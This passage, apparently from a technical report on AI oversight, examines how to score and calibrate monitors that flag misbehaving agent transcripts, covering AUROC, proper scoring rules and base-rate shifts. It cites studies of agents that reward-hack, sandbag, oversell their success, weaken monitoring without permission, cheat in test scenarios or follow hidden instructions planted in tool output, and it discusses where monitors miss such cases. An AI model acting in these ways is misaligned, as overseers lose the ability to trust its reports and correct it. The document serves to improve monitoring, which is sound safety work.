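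The weights on thresholds differ between monitors, even on the same transcripts. The two calibrated monitors described earlier each recognise only one group. For the high-group monitor, 99% of the weight falls on a threshold of 0.55%, which it reports for everything outside the high group. For the low-group monitor, 90% falls on 0.1%. Their AUROCs are 0.761 and 0.915 respectively, and part of that gap comes from the difference in weights. Hand proposed the H-measure, which applies the same weights to every monitor. Dimitriadis and colleagues note that it belongs to a family of proper scores that also includes the Brier and log scores.

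AUROC is the chance that a monitor orders a random pair correctly. This definition involves no thresholds and is the same for every monitor. Hand's objection matters when people use AUROC to predict how well decisions will turn out. The full ROC curve is a better guide. Dimitriadis and colleagues prove that the ROC curves of two calibrated monitors cross as often as the curves that plot each monitor's penalty against the threshold. If the ROC curve of one of these monitors lies above the other's throughout, that monitor is better under every proper score. The curves of the high-group and low-group monitors cross, so which monitor is better depends on the score.

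### Detection rates at low false-alarm rates

A team with few reviewers uses only the left edge of the ROC curve. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the 10,000 transcripts already produce about 99 false alarms. Rates up to that point make up only 1% of the range of false-alarm rates that AUROC covers.

Researchers ran into the same problem with privacy attacks that infer whether a particular person's data was used to train a model. An attack that exposes one person in 1,000 with certainty and guesses about everyone else has an AUROC of about 0.5005. An attack that is very slightly better than guessing for everybody can have the same AUROC, but only the first is a serious threat. Researchers now often report detection rates at very low false-alarm rates, and draw ROC curves with logarithmic axes to make those rates visible. A similar proposal for misbehaviour monitors is to report detection rates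 at false-alarm rates of 0.1%, 1% and 5%.

The next table does this for the example. It assumes that when a threshold falls inside a tied group, the monitor flags a random part of the group.

| Monitor | AUROC | Detected at 0.1% | Detected at 1% | Detected at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (honest) | 0.937 | 13% | 55% | 74% |
| B (exaggerates) | 0.937 | 13% | 55% | 74% |
| C (always 1.14%) | 0.500 | 0.1% | 1% | 5% |
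| High-group monitor | 0.761 | 13% | 53% | 55% |
| Low-group monitor | 0.915 | 1% | 10% | 51% |

The low-group monitor has a much higher AUROC than the high-group monitor, but at a false-alarm rate of 1% it detects a fifth as much misbehaviour. Choosing by AUROC would be a bad mistake for a team with few reviewers, which it can avoid by comparing detection rates.

A real monitor can have a similarly high AUROC but miss many cases at its threshold. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested monitors that read a model's activations. One monitor, which combined activations with features of the text to recognise high-stakes requests, had an AUROC of 0.957. At a threshold meant to keep false alarms to 5%, it detected 64% of those requests. The detection rate was low partly because the threshold was cautious. Gao had only 69 benign requests for setting it, which made it so strict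 that just 0.7% of benign test requests exceeded it.

Gao also used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which a tool's output contains a hidden malicious instruction, and asked whether the agent would carry it out. Each case consisted of ten attempts. One probe had an AUROC of 0.92 over single attempts but, at the 5% setting, detected none of the 38 cases with a successful attack. A second probe allows a fairer comparison because its AUROC was calculated over whole cases. That AUROC was 0.80, and the probe detected two of the 38.

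A false-alarm rate needs to be reported with its unit, such as per step or per task. If a monitor checks ten steps of a benign task and each step has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm during the task is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

Training a monitor specifically for low false-alarm rates can improve detection there. In an exploratory test, Gao trained a refusal-predicting monitor to maximise only the area under the ROC curve up to a 10% false-alarm rate. AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but detection at the 10% setting rose from 78% to 81%, with fewer false alarms. When Gao targeted the 5% setting instead, detection there fell from 72% to 57%. Gao had already seen the test results when designing this experiment, so it shows that maximising AUROC can conflict with maximising detection at a fixed false-alarm rate, but not how to reconcile the two.

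Detection rates, however, are no better than AUROC at rewarding honesty. A and B have the same rates throughout the table because the threshold moves with the reports. At any one false-alarm rate, the detection rate constrains the reports even less than AUROC does, since it depends only on which transcripts are above the threshold and not on their order on either side.

### The case for grading only the ranking

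Many teams may not need honest probabilities. If a company's reviewers can read 100 transcripts a week, they find the most misbehaviour by reading the 100 that the monitor ranks as most suspicious, whatever probabilities it assigns them. With A or B, they read the high group and find 60 cases, but with C they read 100 at random and find about one. A grade that rates A and B equally, and both far above C, suits this team.

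A team that prefers a threshold to a fixed quota can set one without trusting the numbers. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, use risk control, which chooses the threshold from labelled examples so that the false-alarm rate stays below a chosen limit. In its simpler form, the developer runs the monitor on *n* benign transcripts and lowers the threshold as far as possible while

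(false alarms + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ limit.

With 99 benign transcripts and a false-alarm limit of 5%, the threshold may produce at most four false alarms. This keeps the false-alarm rate within the limit on average over possible sets of benign transcripts. A stricter rule keeps the rate within the limit for all but, say, 5% of such sets.

The stricter form needs more examples. The most cautious usable threshold is the highest report that any of the *n* benign transcripts received. It is too low only if none of the *n* came from the most suspicious-looking share *α* of benign transcripts, which has probability (1 − *α*)ⁿ. Gao calculates that a developer needs 59 independent benign transcripts to bring this probability down to 5% when the false-alarm limit *α* is also 5%. The same formula gives 299 for a limit of 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%.

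These numbers are manageable because benign transcripts are plentiful. The developer could even use ordinary unlabelled traffic. If it contains a few bad transcripts and the monitor ranks them high, they only make the threshold stricter.

Schirmer and colleagues tested the method on wrong solutions to maths problems and on harmful conversations. It kept false alarms within the limits and raised alarms earlier than more elaborate statistical tests, typically halfway through a wrong maths solution. However, a threshold can't make up for a weak signal. The method caught nearly all harmful outputs in one dataset, using a classifier trained on that kind of data, but fewer than 80% in another, using a general-purpose classifier.

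Another argument for the defence is that recalibration can supply probabilities later if somebody needs them. Ranking is harder because it requires evidence about each transcript, whereas turning B into A requires only three corrected numbers. A developer could sensibly choose a monitor by its detection rate first, then use labelled data to correct its probabilities.

### When a ranking isn't enough

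The argument holds for one monitor, one stream of transcripts and a fixed budget. Deciding how large the budget should be takes more than a ranking. A list of the 100 most suspicious transcripts is equally long in a week with little misbehaviour and in a week when a new model version sabotages 1,000 tasks. The sum of honest probabilities would show the difference, because it equals the expected number of cases.

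Risk control depends on new transcripts resembling the examples used to set the threshold. On AgentDojo, Gao set thresholds to keep false alarms within 10%, but the rates on the test cases were 19% to 20%. If the test cases had come from the same distribution as the examples used to set the thresholds, an excess this large would occur less than once in 500 tries. On a benchmark of web tasks, Gao had only 23 independent benign examples, too few for even a 10% limit, so the method set no threshold.

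Recalibration is expensive because bad transcripts are rare. A frequency estimated from *k* bad transcripts has a relative error of about 1/√*k*, so getting the error down to 20% takes 25 of them. In the middle group, where 5% of transcripts are bad, that means about 500 reviews, or $25,000 at $50 each. In the low group it means 25,000 reviews and $1.25 million. A developer can avoid this cost by recalibrating on a test set full of staged misbehaviour, but the resulting probabilities will be wrong in ordinary use, where misbehaviour is rarer. Prati and Johari prove that a monitor that ever gives the same report for a bad transcript and a benign one can be calibrated at no more than one base rate.

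Monitors that share a review queue also need to report comparable numbers. Suppose Monitor A covers half of the company's transcripts. Another monitor covers the other half and ranks just as well, but its reports are 20 times lower: 0.005%, 0.25% and 3%. Each has an AUROC of 0.937. In a shared queue, A's middle group at 5% comes before the other monitor's high group at 3%, so reviewers who read the top 100 transcripts find about 33 cases instead of 60. The shared queue's AUROC is still 0.926, which would barely reflect the loss.

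Prati and Johari found the same effect of pooling in a simulation with five categories of event. When each category had its own scale, AUROC over the pooled scores was 0.07 lower on average than the weighted average of the separate AUROCs. On a common scale, the typical difference was 0.002.

Combining two monitors' evidence about the same transcript depends even more directly on the probabilities they report. If their evidence is independent given the true answer, the combined odds of misbehaviour are the product of the two reported odds, divided by the odds at the base rate. Suppose one monitor's evidence supports 5% and the other's supports 60%, with a base rate of 1.14%. Honest reports combine to 87%. If both monitors exaggerate as B does, they report 50% and 99%, which combine to 99.99%. Two monitors that read the same transcript will often make the same mistakes, so even honest reports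 would need a correction for that overlap.

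## Choosing a proper score when misbehaviour is rare

A company that sets a review budget or pools reports from several monitors needs probabilities as well as a ranking, so its developers need a proper score. An honest monitor does best under any of the infinitely many proper scores, but no real monitor is perfectly honest, and proper scores differ in how heavily they penalise each error. The Brier and log scores differ most in how they penalise errors in small probabilities, which make up nearly all of a monitor's reports when misbehaviour is rare.

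### How each score weights the thresholds

The teams described earlier act when a report exceeds their threshold *c*, and lose *c* for a needless action or 1 − *c* for a miss. If the monitor's belief is *q*, the expected loss is (1 − *q*)*c* from acting and *q*(1 − *c*) from not acting. The worse choice has an expected loss |*q* − *c*| higher than the better one, and decision theorists call this avoidable loss regret. A report *r* causes regret only if the threshold lies between *r* and *q*.

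If a proper score gives each threshold a weight *w*(*c*), the expected extra penalty for reporting *r* instead of *q* is the weighted sum of the regret,

∫ from *r* to *q* of (*q* − *c*) *w*(*c*) d*c*.

A constant weight of 2 gives (*r* − *q*)², the extra penalty under the Brier score. With the weight 1/(*c*(1 − *c*)), the expression inside the integral becomes *q*/*c* − (1 − *q*)/(1 − *c*), and the result is

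*q* ln(*q*/*r*) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *r*)),

the extra penalty under the log score. Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015), in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, trace this view of proper scores to Shuford, Albert and Massengill in 1966 and to Schervish in 1989. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) includes a numerical check of the log version. For one way of combining forecasts, the direct calculation and the sum over thresholds both gave an excess of 0.0891 bits per round.

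The factor of 2 is easy to omit, but without it, evenly weighted thresholds give only half the Brier score. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) equates the Brier score with the plain average, although the factor appears in a proof in its appendix. *Weighted Brier Score* (Zhu, Zheng and Chan, 2024) states the factor explicitly. Omitting it doesn't change any ranking, but it would double a dollar loss calculated from the score.

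The Brier score puts 80% of its weight on thresholds between 10% and 90%, and about 5% on thresholds between 0.05% and 5%. The log score spreads its weight evenly over the log-odds, ln(*c*/(1 − *c*)), so these two ranges get nearly equal weight (4.4 and 4.7).

The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, which is hard to defend for a monitor. If a missed case always costs $10,000, equal weights amount to assuming that a review is equally likely to cost any amount between $0 and $10,000. A $50 review corresponds to a threshold of 0.5%, near the bottom of that range.

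### Two errors with the same Brier penalty

Suppose a monitor's evidence supports a risk of 1 in 1,000, but it reports 1 in 100,000. Another monitor's evidence supports a risk of 50%, but it reports 49.9%.

| Belief | Report | Extra Brier penalty | Extra log penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.001% | 0.000001 | 0.0036 |
| 50% | 49.9% | 0.000001 | 0.000002 |

The Brier score gives the two errors the same tiny extra penalty. Hoessly (2025) points out in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* that this penalty depends on the size of the gap between the predicted and true probabilities, not on the true probability itself. The log score penalises the first error about 1,800 times as much as the second.

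The first error can be expensive. Suppose a million transcripts each carry a 0.1% risk, a review costs $50, and each case found prevents $100,000 of harm. Reviewing every transcript costs $50 million and prevents an expected $100 million of harm, but a company that believes the report of 0.001% reviews none of them. The second error matters only to a team with a threshold between 49.9% and 50%, and that team loses almost nothing.

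The log score also penalises understatement more than overstatement. A monitor that reports 0.1% when its belief is 0.001% receives an extra penalty of 0.0009, about a quarter of the extra penalty for reporting 0.001% when its belief is 0.1%.

### How one transcript can decide a log score

The log score is sensitive to small probabilities, but its penalties have no upper limit. The Korean Space Weather Agency's solar flare forecast had a better Brier score than Trinity College Dublin's, but Dimitriadis and colleagues report that the Korean forecast's average log score was infinite. They quote the economist Reinhard Selten, who rejected the log score because under it, wrongly calling an improbable event impossible is "an unforgivable sin".

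A wrong label can have the same effect as a wrong forecast. Suppose a new monitor improves on Monitor A by recognising that 8,000 of the 9,000 transcripts in the low group are plainly benign. It gives each of those a one-in-a-trillion probability of being bad, and gives 0.9% to each of the other 1,000, which contain all nine expected cases. Its total log penalty is about 19.8 points lower than A's. Then a labeller marks one of the 8,000 as bad by mistake. That transcript adds 27.6 points to the new monitor's penalty and 6.9 to A's, so the new monitor ends up with the worse total. Under the Brier score, the new monitor's advantage is only 0.072 points, but the wrong label reduces it by just 0.002.

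If the scoring program sets a floor by replacing every report below 0.01% with 0.01%, the monitor loses at most ln 10,000, or 9.2 points, on any bad transcript. The score is still proper, because no report has a better expected score than the honest one, but not strictly proper, because all reports of 0.01% or less get the same score.

Capping the penalty at 9.2 makes the score improper, even though it looks like the same fix. A report of zero then gets a penalty of 9.2 on a bad transcript and none on a benign one. If the monitor believes the chance of misbehaviour is 0.02%, its average penalty is 0.00184 for reporting zero and 0.00190 for reporting honestly. Reporting zero gives a lower average penalty than honest reporting for every belief below about 0.027%.

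Putting the floor on the monitor's output, rather than inside the scoring program, forces the monitor to overstate small risks. A million transcripts with a one-in-a-million risk each should contain about one case of misbehaviour. If the monitor can't report a risk below 0.01%, its reports add up to 100 expected cases.

### Murphy curves

Before choosing weights, a developer can look at each threshold separately using a Murphy curve, which plots a monitor's average penalty against the threshold. Ehm and colleagues named the curve after Allan Murphy. The next table gives points on the curves of the three example monitors, as expected penalties per 10,000 transcripts.

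| Threshold | A (honest) | B (exaggerates) | C (always 1.14%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 4.9 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| 0.5% | 13.4 | 49.4 | 49.4 |
| 2% | 26.7 | 26.7 | 111.7 |
| 10% | 52.6 | 97.6 | 102.6 |
| 30% | 49.8 | 274.8 | 79.8 |
| 70% | 34.2 | 44.2 | 34.2 |

Published curves usually double the penalty, so that the area under the curve equals the Brier score. A monitor whose curve is never above another's does at least as well under every proper score. A's curve is never above B's or C's, so A does at least as well as both.

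B does better than C at thresholds from 1% to 10.5%, C does much better from there to 50%, and their curves cross again higher up. Which is better therefore depends on how much weight each threshold gets. C has the better Brier and log scores, but a company that acts at a 2% threshold would lose four times as much with C as with B.

Dimitriadis and colleagues found that the ranking of the solar flare forecasts also changed with the threshold. Dublin's forecast had the lower penalty at thresholds up to about 30%, and the Korean forecast did better above 50%. A user who has to act on small risks should therefore prefer Dublin's, despite its worse Brier score.

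Murphy curves can also expose an odd reporting habit. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (Loveday, Taggart and Khanarmuei, 2023) plots them for thunderstorm forecasts for the seas north of Australia. The curve for the official forecasts spikes at 28% because meteorologists regularly capped their probabilities just below 30%. Users with thresholds between 22% and 29% would have done better with the automated forecast that the meteorologists started from.

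### The dispute over decision curves

Medical statisticians have argued about the Brier score's weights for years. Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017), in *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, imagine a cancer that has spread to the lymph nodes in 20% of patients. Missing the spread is far worse than operating unnecessarily. One test detects 95% of cases but gives false alarms for half the patients without spread. Another detects only half the cases but gives false alarms for 5% of the patients without spread. Doctors should prefer the sensitive test, but it gets a worse Brier score (0.41) than the specific one (0.14). Operating on nobody scores 0.20, and operating on everybody scores 0.80.

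Assel and colleagues recommend net benefit instead. It is the share of patients who are true positives, minus *c*/(1 − *c*) times the share who are false positives, where *c* is the threshold. At a threshold of 5%, 19 needless operations cancel out one useful one. The net benefit is then 0.169 for the sensitive test, 0.158 for operating on everybody, and 0.098 for the specific test (higher is better). A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold.

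Flores and colleagues reply that the two sides are measuring nearly the same thing. If *R*(*c*) is the average penalty at threshold *c* and *b* is the base rate, then

net benefit = *b* − *R*(*c*)/(1 − *c*).

At any one threshold, a decision curve and a Murphy curve therefore rank models identically. The remaining objection is that the Brier score averages over thresholds that no doctor would use. Flores and colleagues accept this and propose averaging only over a plausible range of thresholds.

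For thresholds between 5% and 20%, their restricted Brier score is 0.12 for the sensitive test and 0.18 for the specific one, so the sensitive test does better, as the doctors judged. Operating on everybody scores 0.20, slightly worse than the specific test, because it has no net benefit at a threshold of 20%. One result in the same simulation looks wrong. A model that understates risk scores 0.16, better than the 0.17 of a supposedly well-calibrated model that ranks patients identically. A proper score can't favour the first model on average if the second is well calibrated, so the second probably wasn't.

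Assel and colleagues object to using the Brier score to decide which test doctors should adopt, a narrower criticism than their title suggests. They use the score themselves in the early stages of building a model. Net benefit at one threshold suits the choice of test if everyone agrees on the threshold, but it rewards a reported probability only for being on the right side of that threshold.

### Scores limited to a range of thresholds

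To restrict a score to thresholds between *a* and *b*, first clip the report: replace anything below *a* with *a* and anything above *b* with *b*. Call the result *ρ*. The clipped Brier score is

*ρ*² − *a*² for a benign transcript and (1 − *ρ*)² − (1 − *b*)² for a bad one.

The subtracted terms make the penalty zero when the report is on the right side of every threshold in the range. The clipped log score works the same way and charges

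ln((1 − *a*)/(1 − *ρ*)) for a benign transcript and ln(*b*/*ρ*) for a bad one.

Dividing the clipped Brier score by 2(*b* − *a*) gives the average penalty over evenly spread thresholds.

Clipping can reverse a choice between real models. Flores and colleagues compared four models that predict breast cancer. Guidelines disagree on whether to recommend the preventive drug tamoxifen at a risk of 1.66%, 2% or 3%. The model tuned to a 2% threshold had the worst Brier and log scores of the four, with a log score of 0.193 against 0.155 for its untuned version. When the score was clipped to thresholds from 1.66% to 3%, the tuned model had the best score, 0.0123 against 0.0153.

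### A range for a misbehaviour monitor

A developer can calculate the range from costs. Suppose a review costs *K*, a bad transcript that nobody reviews causes harm *H*, and a review prevents a share *d* of that harm. Reviewing is worthwhile when *q* × *d* × *H* exceeds *K*, so the threshold for *q* is *K*/(*dH*).

If a review costs $50 and always prevents the harm, and the harm costs between $1,000 and $100,000, the thresholds range from 5% down to 0.05%. If reviews prevented only half the harm, both figures would double.

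The developer must also decide how to spread the weight within the range. Spreading it evenly would put 91% of it on thresholds above 0.5%, which correspond to harms below $10,000. Spreading it evenly in log-odds, as the clipped log score does, puts about half on each side of 0.5%. Zhu and colleagues prefer a smooth curve, such as one that peaks at a threshold of 1/8 and tails off on both sides. Flores and colleagues object that practitioners can name plausible limits but can't easily say how wide such a curve should be.

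The table applies the clipped log score to the three monitors and to the two calibrated monitors that each recognise only one group.

| Monitor | Brier | Log | Clipped log, 0.05% to 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (honest) | 0.0076 | 0.0317 | 0.0085 |
| Low-group monitor | 0.0103 | 0.0407 | 0.0085 |
| B (exaggerates) | 0.0274 | 0.0940 | 0.0146 |
| High-group monitor | 0.0078 | 0.0403 | 0.0171 |
| C (always 1.14%) | 0.0113 | 0.0623 | 0.0277 |

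The high-group monitor nearly matches A on the Brier score, but its clipped score is twice A's because it gives 9,900 transcripts the same report of 0.55%. B has the worst Brier and log scores, but its clipped score is about half of C's. Its reports of 50% and 99% don't hurt its clipped score, since a team with any threshold below 5% should review those transcripts anyway.

Flores and colleagues caution that averages of this kind are easy to interpret only if a missed case costs the same in every scenario. For a monitor, the harm from a missed case varies, while the cost of a review stays fairly constant. If the harm is equally likely to fall anywhere between $1,000 and $100,000 on a logarithmic scale, the expected loss on 10,000 transcripts, compared with perfect knowledge, is about $208,000 with A or the low-group monitor, $345,000 with B, $352,000 with the high-group monitor and $418,000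 with C. This average is also a proper score, with weights proportional to 1/*c*². The ranking is unchanged, but B's lead over the high-group monitor almost disappears because the two lead to the same decisions at the lowest thresholds, which now carry the most weight.

### Reports that a clipped score leaves unrewarded

A score limited to thresholds between 0.05% and 5% does not reward accuracy outside that range. Reports of 5%, 60% and 99% all get one score, and reports of 0.05% and 0.0001% both get another. This does not make the review decision itself any worse. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model can support good decisions if it is calibrated within the band of thresholds that people use.

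The clipped score can hide differences that matter for other uses of the reports. The low-group monitor ties with A although it reports 10.5% for every transcript in the middle and high groups. If reviewers had time for only 100 transcripts, they would find about 60 cases with A and about ten with the low-group monitor. Clipping also causes trouble in training because the score is flat outside the range. If a monitor reports 0.001% for a bad transcript, gradient descent will not raise the report. A developer can avoid this by training with the ordinary log score and using the clipped score only to choose between finished monitors.

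If the company also cuts off agents when the reported probability exceeds 50%, the developer can add the penalty at that threshold to the score. *Likelihood-ratio calibration using prior-weighted proper scoring rules* (2013) describes proper scores built this way, as a sum over several applications, each with its own threshold. The added penalty distinguishes A from the low-group monitor, because only A reports more than 50% for the high group.

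Adding a tenth of the Brier score to the clipped log score makes it strictly proper again, because every threshold then has some weight. In the example, A would score 0.0093 and the low-group monitor 0.0095, and the order of the other three would not change.

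## Test sets that do not match deployment

So far, the example monitors have been scored on transcripts with the same share of misbehaviour as the company's ordinary traffic. Real test sets usually have a larger share, because misbehaviour is rare and developers collect or stage enough of it to fill a large part of the set, often half. A monitor that learns to report calibrated probabilities on such a set will be miscalibrated in deployment.

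### How the base rate changes an honest report

Bayes' rule splits the odds of misbehaviour into two factors:

*q*/(1 − *q*) = [P(*X* | *Y* = 1) / P(*X* | *Y* = 0)] × [*b*/(1 − *b*)].

The first factor is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as common the monitor's evidence *X* is among bad transcripts as among benign ones. The second is the odds at the base rate *b*. Let *t* be the base rate in the test set and *u* the base rate in use. If nothing else differs between the two, the likelihood ratio stays the same, and

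odds in use = odds on the test × [*u*/(1 − *u*)] / [*t*/(1 − *t*)].

Suppose a monitor reports a 90% probability of misbehaviour, and that report is honest on a test set where half the transcripts contain misbehaviour. The reported odds are 9 to 1, and the divisor is 1 because *t* is 50%. If one transcript in 1,000 contains misbehaviour in deployment, the odds there are 9 × 1/999, a probability of about 0.9%. Counting transcripts gives the same answer. If the monitor's evidence appears in 90% of bad transcripts and 10% of benign ones, then among a million deployment transcripts it appears in 900 of the 1,000 bad ones and 99,900 of the benign ones, so about 0.9% of the transcripts with that evidence are bad.

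On a half-and-half test set made from the same kinds of transcripts as the earlier example, the honest reports for the low, middle and high groups are 8%, 82% and 99.2%, instead of Monitor A's 0.1%, 5% and 60%. These reports have a Brier score of 0.074 on the test set, far better than the 0.25 of a constant 50%. In ordinary traffic, the same reports imply 1,556 cases, when there are only 114. Their Brier score there is 0.068, slightly better than on the test set but far worse than the 0.011 of a constant 1.14%.

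### Scoring a test set at another base rate

A developer can find this problem without collecting a single new transcript. For the Brier score, the log score or any other average penalty,

score at base rate *u* = *u* × (average penalty on bad transcripts) + (1 − *u*) × (average penalty on benign transcripts).

This is the same as weighting each bad transcript by *u*/*t* and each benign one by (1 − *u*)/(1 − *t*). The weights multiply the odds of a bad outcome by the same factor as the odds formula, so under a strictly proper score the best report is the corrected probability. At a target of 1.14%, the reports of 8%, 82% and 99.2% score 0.068, the same as they would in deployment. Correcting them gives Monitor A's reports, which score 0.0076.

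A prompted monitor also needs a base rate to assume in its answers. *Research sabotage in ML codebases* tested language models as auditors of research code, some of it deliberately sabotaged. It prompted the models to be better calibrated and keep their probabilities closer to 50%, but they often failed to. That advice may suit a test in which sabotage is common, but in ordinary traffic, where sabotage is rare, it would make nearly every reported probability far too high.

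Reweighting can't supply evidence that the test set lacks. If 0.1% of transcripts in deployment are bad, reweighting a half-and-half test set to match makes each benign transcript count 999 times as much as a bad one, so the result depends on rare mistakes on benign transcripts. Suppose a monitor flags every bad transcript and none of 1,500 benign ones. Its false-alarm rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.2%, and at that rate only a third of its flags in deployment would be right.

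### Test sets and measured rates

Test sets commonly contain equal numbers of misbehaving and benign samples. In *AutoMonitor-Bench*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) paired 1,505 samples of misbehaviour with 1,505 benign ones. They asked 22 language models, mostly inexpensive ones, for a yes-or-no verdict on each sample. The misbehaviour included insecure code, answers swayed by a misleading hint, and attempts to game an evaluation.

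The benchmark can't test calibration, because the monitors give no probabilities. But it reports the miss rate and the false-alarm rate separately, so readers can calculate what fraction of flags would be correct at another base rate, provided the two rates stay the same. The table shows this fraction for Gemini 2.5 Flash with three kinds of prompt.

| Prompt | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Flags right at 50% | Flags right at 2% | Flags right at 0.1% |
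|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 15% | 36% | 70% | 4.6% | 0.24% |
| Verdict with quoted evidence | 7% | 58% | 62% | 3.2% | 0.16% |
| Verdict after worked examples | 11% | 46% | 66% | 3.8% | 0.19% |

Most flags on the benchmark are correct, but at a base rate of 0.1% a reviewer would have to read over 400 flagged transcripts to find one that shows misbehaviour.

The right base rate is hard to establish. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined about 8,600 real coding sessions for the research organisation Transluce. The study looked for agents that oversold their success and agents that weakened monitoring or review without permission. Zhang counted a case as severe if it was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as unreviewed code going straight into production.

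| Sessions | Severe monitor evasion | Severe overselling |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat, a public dataset | 1.9% of 4,990 | 1.8% of 4,788 |
| Transluce's own traffic | 0.0% of 3,671 | 0.1% of 3,627 |

The article's headline figure of around 2% for each behaviour thus applies only to the public sessions. A company that used it for traffic like Transluce's would overstate the risk at least tenfold.

These rates also come from a language-model judge, which is itself a monitor and makes errors. If the judge wrongly labelled 1% of clean sessions as severe, about half of the 1.9% would be false alarms. Zhang refined the judge's instructions, taking particular care to avoid such errors.

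The base rate can also jump when a company changes the model it runs. The AI safety company Gray Swan tested agents in 25 scenarios that gave them a chance to cheat (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. At those base rates, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 9 would support reporting a 7% probability of cheating for the first model and 94% for the second. The base rates don't measure cheating in ordinary work, since Gray Swan built the scenarios to test for it.

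### AI auditors and their false alarms

In November 2026, news reports described AI auditors that caught most reward hacking but gave reviewers large numbers of false alarms. The reports appear to describe a pilot by Hall and Thompson (2026), *How reliably can AI audit AI?* They used newer models to rerun a test that METR (2025) had built from 10,919 agent transcripts. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, METR's best monitors had caught 87% of reward hacking and 78% of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). At the same rate, Hall and Thompson's strongest auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging.

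OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* reports detection rates of 98% for reward hacking and 71% to 81% for sandbagging, with 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. The ratio of false alarms to catches depends on how common misbehaviour is. With 98% detection and a 5% false-alarm rate, the reported ratio implies a base rate of about 3%. At a base rate of 0.1%, the same auditor would raise about 102,000 false alarms for every 2,000 catches.

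METR warns that the frequency of misbehaviour in its dataset is not a base rate, because its staff found many of the cases by searching for suspicious keywords and anomalous scores.

Hall and Thompson conclude that the auditors they tested are not a feasible way to catch nearly every case of misbehaviour, but are extremely useful for estimating how common it is. Developers can rely on such an estimate only if they know the auditor's false-alarm rate on their own traffic. If an auditor flags a share *F* of transcripts, detects a share *d* of the bad ones and has a false-alarm rate *a*, the estimated base rate is (*F* − *a*)/(*d* − *a*). Suppose it flags 7% of a developer's traffic and detects 98% of bad transcripts. The estimate is 2.2% if the false-alarm rate is 5%, but 1.1% if it is 6%, so an error of one percentage point in that rate halves the estimate.

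### When more than the base rate changes

The odds formula assumes that bad transcripts in deployment look like the bad ones in the test set, and that benign transcripts look like the benign ones. Artificial misbehaviour puts the first assumption in doubt. Yang and colleagues provoked much of the misbehaviour in their test set by inserting misleading cues into tasks, and they kept only cases with a clear contrast between the bad and the benign response. They acknowledge that, for evaluation gaming, they prioritised verifiable labels over naturalness. In METR's dataset, most of the sandbagging came from a model that METR had instructed to sandbag. METR found no natural examples of the most severe kinds of misbehaviour.

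A monitor that Yang and colleagues trained shows how large the resulting error can be. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to recognise insecure code, then tested it on insecure code and on coding tasks where a model had gamed the evaluation.

| Type of misbehaviour | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Likelihood ratio of "no flag" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 0.3% | 2.9% | 0.003 |
| Gaming an evaluation | 89.9% | 1.0% | 0.91 |

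The last column divides the miss rate by the share of benign samples that the monitor leaves unflagged. Suppose 2% of transcripts in deployment contain misbehaviour, and a developer knows this but has tested the monitor only on insecure code. The developer would calculate a chance of about 0.006% that an unflagged transcript contains misbehaviour. If the misbehaviour in deployment were all gaming, the actual chance would be 1.8%, about 300 times higher.

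Artificial cases can also be too easy to recognise. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) measured how well transcripts from simulated coding tasks pass for real ones. The realism win rate, which is higher for more realistic transcripts, averaged 4.6% in audits for reward hacking, but rose to 32.8% when the auditing program had real system prompts, tools and codebases. If a test set takes its bad transcripts from simulations and its benign ones from real traffic, a monitor can score well by recognising the simulation, which does not help in deployment. METR reduced a similar risk by passing all reasoning traces, including benign ones, through the editing step that removed mentions of the instruction to misbehave.

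*Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators* (Griffin, Makins and colleagues at AISI, 2026) found that a monitor's measured miss rate depends heavily on how the evaluators made the test cases.

The mix of benign transcripts can also differ between the test set and deployment. An agent that tries honestly and fails may look more suspicious than one that succeeds, so *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) counts false alarms separately for honest failures and honest successes. Suppose a monitor flags 20% of the failures and 2% of the successes. Its false-alarm rate is 11% on a test set with equal numbers of each, but 3.8% in deployment if one benign task in ten fails. A developer who knows the share of benign tasks that fail in deployment can reweight these two groups in the same way as bad and benign transcripts.

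A change in the base rate alone doesn't affect AUROC, so comparing AUROC across datasets is a partial check on whether anything else has changed. The best monitor in *Building Black-box Scheming Monitors* had an AUROC of 99.3% on its training data and 93.9% on a test set from another source. A different base rate can't explain that fall. Some of it may come from choosing the best of many prompts on the training data, and the rest would have to come from differences between the transcripts. An unchanged AUROC, however, wouldn't prove that the likelihood ratios are unchanged.

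### What companies report

OpenAI and Anthropic both test their internal monitors on synthetic attacks, which are transcripts built to contain the harmful actions a misaligned model might take. GovAI finds that the published results don't let outsiders judge how well the monitoring works. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag the synthetic attacks, but later filters can discard a flagged transcript before anybody reads it, and the company doesn't report how many of the attacks reach a human reader. OpenAI reports that its monitor flags every real transcript that employees had flagged independently, but GovAI points out that this result means little if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour.

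GovAI recommends that companies publish four figures:

- the share of model outputs that they monitor, for each type of deployment
- the share of synthetic attacks that reach human review
- the share of those that reviewers escalate
- the time between an attack and its detection.

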